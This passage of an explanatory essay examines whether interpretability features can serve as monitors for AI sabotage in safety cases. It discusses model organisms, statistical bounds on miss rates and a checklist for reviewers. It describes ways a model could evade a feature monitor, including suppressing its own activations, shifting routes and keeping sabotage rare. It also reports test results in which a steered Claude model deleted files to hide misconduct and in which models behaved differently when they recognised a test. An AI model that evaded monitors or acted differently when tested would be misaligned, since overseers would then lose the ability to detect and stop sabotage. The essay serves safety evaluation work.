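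Much of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to test detection methods. If ablating a feature stops an organism's misbehaviour, the company concludes that the feature causes it. The company also runs games in which a red team builds an organism to misbehave in a particular context without being caught. It also steers features to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test.

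Grosse presented the sketch as hypothetical and concluded that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage. He acknowledged that reliable features of high concern are hard to find, that features may not separate harmful contexts from benign ones, and that model organisms may not resemble real misalignment. Finding the features is hard partly because they should almost never activate in ordinary sessions, and an autoencoder learns only features that occur in its training data. The company would need activations from transcripts of harmful behaviour, or from a model it had altered to behave badly, and would then have to hope that the same features activate in genuine sabotage.

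### The objection and the reply

In the discussion of *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that ablation cannot establish C1.1. Ablating features in model organisms gives some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but leaves it far from certain that sabotage requires them. An unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage, or features might describe the mechanism badly. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models become more intelligent, because they can then find more ways to commit sabotage.

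The refusal experiments support this objection, because a researcher who had tested Gemma only on requests about crime would have called its safety direction necessary for refusal in general.

A second commenter replied that the evidence would be strong if researchers found a feature that was necessary for every case of misbehaviour in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and found it with very little optimisation on those cases. The commenter would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model. This would cut the risk from deployment more than fivefold, provided that an alarm produced convincing evidence against the model and led to a shutdown.

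The claim defended here is weaker than C1.1, because an 80% chance of catching an attempt is very different from the model being unable to avoid the monitor. Even this weaker claim depends on several steps.

Feature F can be necessary for sabotage in the model organisms without exceeding the alarm threshold, so researchers should also record F during each act of sabotage. If F exceeds the threshold each time, ablation can give them a reason to expect this to continue. F might be active in every organism only because the researchers trained them all on transcripts with a similar style. Ablating F would then leave the sabotage in place and reveal the coincidence.

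The inference from organisms to the deployed model is much weaker. The company in the sketch has only three organisms, and one reader estimated a roughly one in three chance that the monitor would fail completely in deployment even after succeeding on all three. Laplace's rule of succession gives a slightly lower chance of failure. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For three organisms this is 4/5, which happens to match the 80% in the reply. To be 95% confident that the monitor would fail on fewer than 20% of such models, researchers would need to test it on 14 organisms without a failure.

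Both calculations treat the deployed model as one more random draw from the population that produced the organisms. But a model whose misalignment arose by accident in ordinary training may be very different from one that researchers trained to misbehave. Diversity among the organisms also matters, because 14 organisms made in the same way may all commit sabotage by the same mechanism and provide little more evidence than one.

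The condition about optimisation guards against features that pass by luck. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 10% chance of passing the test on any one organism. Its chance of passing on all five organisms is then 1 in 100,000. A pass on all five would be strong evidence if researchers had named the feature in advance, but if they searched a million features, they should expect about ten irrelevant ones to pass by chance.

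Whether an 80% chance of detection cuts risk fivefold depends on how misses are correlated. Suppose the model would make 100 attempts and the company shuts it down at the first alarm. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of going undetected, the model makes an average of only 0.25 undetected attempts before an alarm. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect the route this model uses, the average is 20, because all 100 attempts go undetected in that case. This is the fivefold reduction, and the second scenario is also the more plausible one.

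Another comment pointed out that C1.1 needs support from two other claims, that staff would recognise the sabotage when they analysed a flagged session and that they would stop it before it did harm. If F flags 80% of attempts, staff recognise 90% of those, and they stop in time 90% of the attempts they recognise, the company prevents about 65% of attempts and reduces the risk less than threefold.

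The second commenter doubted that researchers would find a feature that met both conditions, and worried about false alarms. The sketch allows very few false alarms. If F activates in one benign session in 100,000, a million sessions produce about ten, which is already more than a handful.

### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose researchers ablate F in 50 sabotage scenarios and see no sabotage. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound u is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

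u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, u is about 5.8%. When n is large, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The formula assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the situations the claim covers. If the 50 trials were ten repetitions of each of five scenarios, the researchers have tested only five scenarios, so by the same formula with n = 5, the model could sabotage every time in up to 45% of scenarios of that kind. The bound does not apply to other kinds of scenario, however many trials the researchers run.

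For a monitoring claim, the relevant trials are acts of sabotage. A company that watches a million harmless sessions learns how often F raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses sabotage. If F was active in all 50 acts of sabotage by a model organism, the miss rate for that organism could still be 5.8%. If nobody has ever seen the deployed model commit sabotage, there are no trials for that model, and any estimate of its miss rate assumes that it resembles the model organisms.

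A model might also deliberately keep its sabotage rare. A deployed model answers far more queries than testers can send it, as Anthropic points out in the system card (the report on pre-release tests) for Claude Opus 4.5. A model that inserted a security flaw once in 10,000 sessions would have a 74% chance of inserting none in 3,000 tests, but would insert about 100 in a million sessions.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.5 could do something like this deliberately. It told the model how many times it would run and that 10% of those runs would be tests, then asked it to output a code word at least once outside the tests and never during them. Opus 4.5 failed unless the number of runs was trivially small. When Anthropic let it reason at length without monitoring, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 runs. This is close to the maximum of about 70% for a model that cannot tell tests from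 other runs and outputs the word at a fixed random rate. Anthropic considers unmonitored reasoning unrealistic for now because developers can easily read current models' reasoning.

### How sabotage could bypass the feature

A correct test result can become out of date. Suppose a company penalises a model during training whenever F activates. Training can reduce the penalty by removing the sabotage, or by shifting it to a route that does not involve F. Grosse's sketch therefore includes a precaution against training objectives that use the features the safety case relies on.

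Choosing between models can have a similar effect without any such training. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 70 never commit sabotage, 20 do so by a route that activates F, and 10 do so by a route that does not. A monitor on F would catch two-thirds of the models that commit sabotage. If the company rejects the 20 models that trigger the monitor and deploys one of the remaining 80 at random, the chance of deploying a sabotaging model falls from 30% to 12.5%. But the monitor would catch none of the remaining sabotaging models, so the company cannot count it again as a safeguard in deployment.

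Ordinary updates are also a risk, because further training can change the direction that represents a concept and how later layers use it.

A capable model might hide from the monitor without being trained to. Grosse assumed that a model could not learn to manipulate its own activations without a training signal, and noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One commenter on the sketch suggested asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, then checking whether larger models do this better. A model that could write a normal guide with that feature almost inactive might also be able to suppress a feature for sabotage.

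The commenter who gave the 80% figure suggested that model organisms might mislead researchers by coordinating to route their misbehaviour through one feature, which would make that feature look necessary. The commenter thought this would be hard for an ASL-4 model but said that claim would need its own evaluation.

### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers have used steering to support safety assessments of released models. They worried mainly that a model might behave well in tests only because it recognises them. The relevant claim is that the model's representation of being tested is not necessary for its good behaviour.

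Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that suppressed this representation. In one scenario, the model worked as an assistant at a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students. A scan was about to reveal the sharing, but a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused emphatically. When the researchers suppressed a vector derived from the difference between a prompt about a test and a prompt about an ordinary conversation, the model deleted the files.

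The model's normal answer had not mentioned a test, so unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also gave two other possible explanations, that the steering damaged the model's reasoning or that it pushed the model into taking every available action without considering the ethics.

The effects varied between tests and were weaker in Opus 4.5, although Anthropic used somewhat different vectors and evaluations for the two models.

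| Model | Test | Effect of suppression on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Research sabotage, 50 prompts | Rose from 0 to one or a few cases |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | Stayed at 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Automated audits, 50 prompts | Rose with several vectors, and the largest rises clearly exceeded those from random features |
| Opus 4.5 | Research sabotage and "Framing for Crimes" | No change |
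| Opus 4.5 | Blackmail | Rose slightly with some vectors but not with random features |
| Opus 4.5 | Automated audits | Rose modestly, while random features had a similar but weaker effect |

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of an interpretability research agenda, reports that Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% after suppression.

If suppression produced three cases of research sabotage in 50 trials, compared with none in 50 without it, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight, so counts this small need careful interpretation. The comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4 is much clearer. It misbehaved on over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios, so recognition of the test cannot explain most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, provided that the steering did suppress that recognition.

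That condition is hard to verify. For Opus 4.5, the researchers steered only the middle layer, at 0.25 times the average length of its activations, which was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. Steering at this strength can turn an activation of average length by at most about 14 degrees, and it subtracts the same amount however strongly the model represents the test. A strong representation could therefore partly remain, and later layers could rebuild it.

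In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua criticised the Opus 4.5 experiment on these grounds. His research group had supplied some of the prompts used for Anthropic's vectors. He argued that Anthropic should steer several layers at once and try to eliminate the model's spoken references to testing, which would give more confidence that unspoken awareness had fallen too. A commenter replied that steering might only make a model less willing to mention the test. Hua thought that spoken and unspoken awareness would probably fall together, especially when the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of a model talking about tests.

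Hua's group also had something close to a positive control. They trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, and steering then made those models show their deployment behaviour during a test. The method can therefore work when researchers know the difference exists, but it may still fail on a model that acquired the difference in some other way.

A vector may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If one of Anthropic's vectors combined awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour even if awareness played no part. Anthropic could not rule this out but considered it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts did not refer to good or bad conduct.

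To test whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 respond ten times to each of 100 prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' natural activity predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Together, the experiments support the claim that the representation of being tested contributes to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some tests. The model still mostly behaved well when the representation was suppressed, which is evidence that the representation is not necessary, but the suppression may have been incomplete.

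The question remains open for later models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that it had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Internal evidence in sabotage risk reports

Anthropic's published risk reports give interpretability a smaller role than the 2024 sketch did. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. No decision under Anthropic's scaling policy depended on this pilot, because the company had decided that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the capability threshold that would make such a report necessary (Anthropic, 2025).

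Bowman later said that the usual plan for a safety case, which is to argue from a model's limited capability, its alignment or outside control, had proved inadequate for current models. Work on a real deployment had revealed constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and identified four general claims that count against sabotage. One is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of the relevant kind of misalignment. That assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Another claim is that the model could not have undermined the assessment, and the report discusses awareness of testing under that heading.

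Interpretability is therefore one of four sources of evidence for one of four general claims. An error about a single feature would weaken this argument much less than it would the 2024 sketch, where C1.1 depended directly on the features. But the sources are not fully independent. If Opus 4.6 recognises that a scenario is simulated, its behaviour and its recorded activations may both differ from those in real use. This problem affects monitoring of pilot use less, so agreement between pilot use and the simulations is stronger support than agreement between two kinds of evidence from the same simulations.

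### Stating the assumptions

All of these arguments rely on assumptions that a reader can easily overlook. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers must disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an observed result. In a patching experiment, for example, researchers may assume that the chosen components include every causal path, that the patch does not activate a dormant path, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

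Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score on some test instead of these assumptions. A large ablation effect shows what happened when the researchers intervened, but it does not by itself show why the result identifies a particular mechanism. Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found the following.

| Question | Result for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions? | None did, 6 discussed some assumptions and 4 stated none |
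| Does it test whether the assumptions could be false? | None did fully, and 3 included a partial sensitivity analysis |
| Does it use a test score in place of stated assumptions? | 5 did, 3 did so partly and 2 did not |

Both papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were mainly about the failures of existing methods.

Two people then coded 30 papers, and neither recorded a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Under a strict rule, they counted 19 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, and under a looser rule, 26. This larger audit is weaker than it looks because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details. An abstract could hardly contain a section on assumptions, so the result of 0 in 30 was almost inevitable. The coders' agreement was also low, at 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score in their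 place, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The smaller audit searched the main text, but Lin chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Some of its codes are also debatable. For example, it records no test of assumptions for the study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues, even though they searched for subsets of heads that would reveal an incomplete circuit and found large discrepancies.

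Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on the exact counts. They ask researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or at least state a possible refutation of each core assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They accept that such a list could become boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from formal compliance.

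The last requirement is especially useful for a safety case. C1.1 assumes that every route to sabotage activates a known feature. If one route does not, the monitor gives no protection against a model that uses that route, and the company needs to say which other safeguard would stop the model.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check a claim about a component in the following order.

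1. Find out how the safety case uses the component: to raise an alarm, to prevent the behaviour by removal, to produce good behaviour by steering, or to explain the behaviour. Reject evidence for one use as proof of another.
2. Ask for the behaviour's definition, the scoring threshold, the range of inputs and the exact intervention. Replace "depends on" and "is responsible for" with a claim that an experiment could refute.
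3. Count independent scenarios, and for a monitor count acts of sabotage. Calculate the upper bound even when there were no failures.
4. Ask how many components the researchers considered and whether they chose this one before seeing the test cases.
5. Compare the result with random interventions of the same size, and check that the model can still do its ordinary work.
6. If an ablation changed nothing, ask whether the researchers searched for backups and whether their method finds backups that are known to exist. If steering changed nothing, ask for a case in which the same procedure works.
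7. Ask how the model organisms differ from one another and from the deployed model. Look for organisms made by people who did not know which feature the monitor uses.
8. Check whether the company has used the feature in training or in choosing the model, and whether it repeats the tests after each update.
9. Ask what the company would do if the central assumption were false, and which safeguard would then protect against the behaviour.

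Items 3 and 7 would probably have changed C1.1 the most, because the sketch has only three organisms and cannot include sabotage by the deployed model itself.

### A claim that the evidence could support

With better evidence than the sketch assumed, a company could defend a revised version of C1.1. The numbers here are invented.

> Fourteen teams each used a different method to train a model organism that inserts faults into code. Feature F, which the company chose before these tests, exceeded the alarm threshold during every recorded act of sabotage. Ablating F at every layer stopped the sabotage in the test scenarios, and the organisms could still write working code. If the deployed model's way of committing sabotage is like a random draw from the same range of methods, the chance that F would miss it is below 20%, with 95% confidence. The company has never seen the deployed model commit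 sabotage, so it has no direct evidence for this assumption. The company has not used F to train or select the model, and it will repeat the tests after every update. A second monitor, which does not use F, checks all code before release.

This version drops the word "unable" and treats the ablation as supporting evidence, while the alarm is based on F's recorded activity. It also lets a reviewer estimate the remaining risk. Suppose F misses 20% of attempts and the second monitor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 2% of attempts escape both. If every attempt that escapes the second monitor also escapes F, 10% escape both. The company therefore needs to test the two monitors on the same acts of sabotage before it claims the 2% figure.
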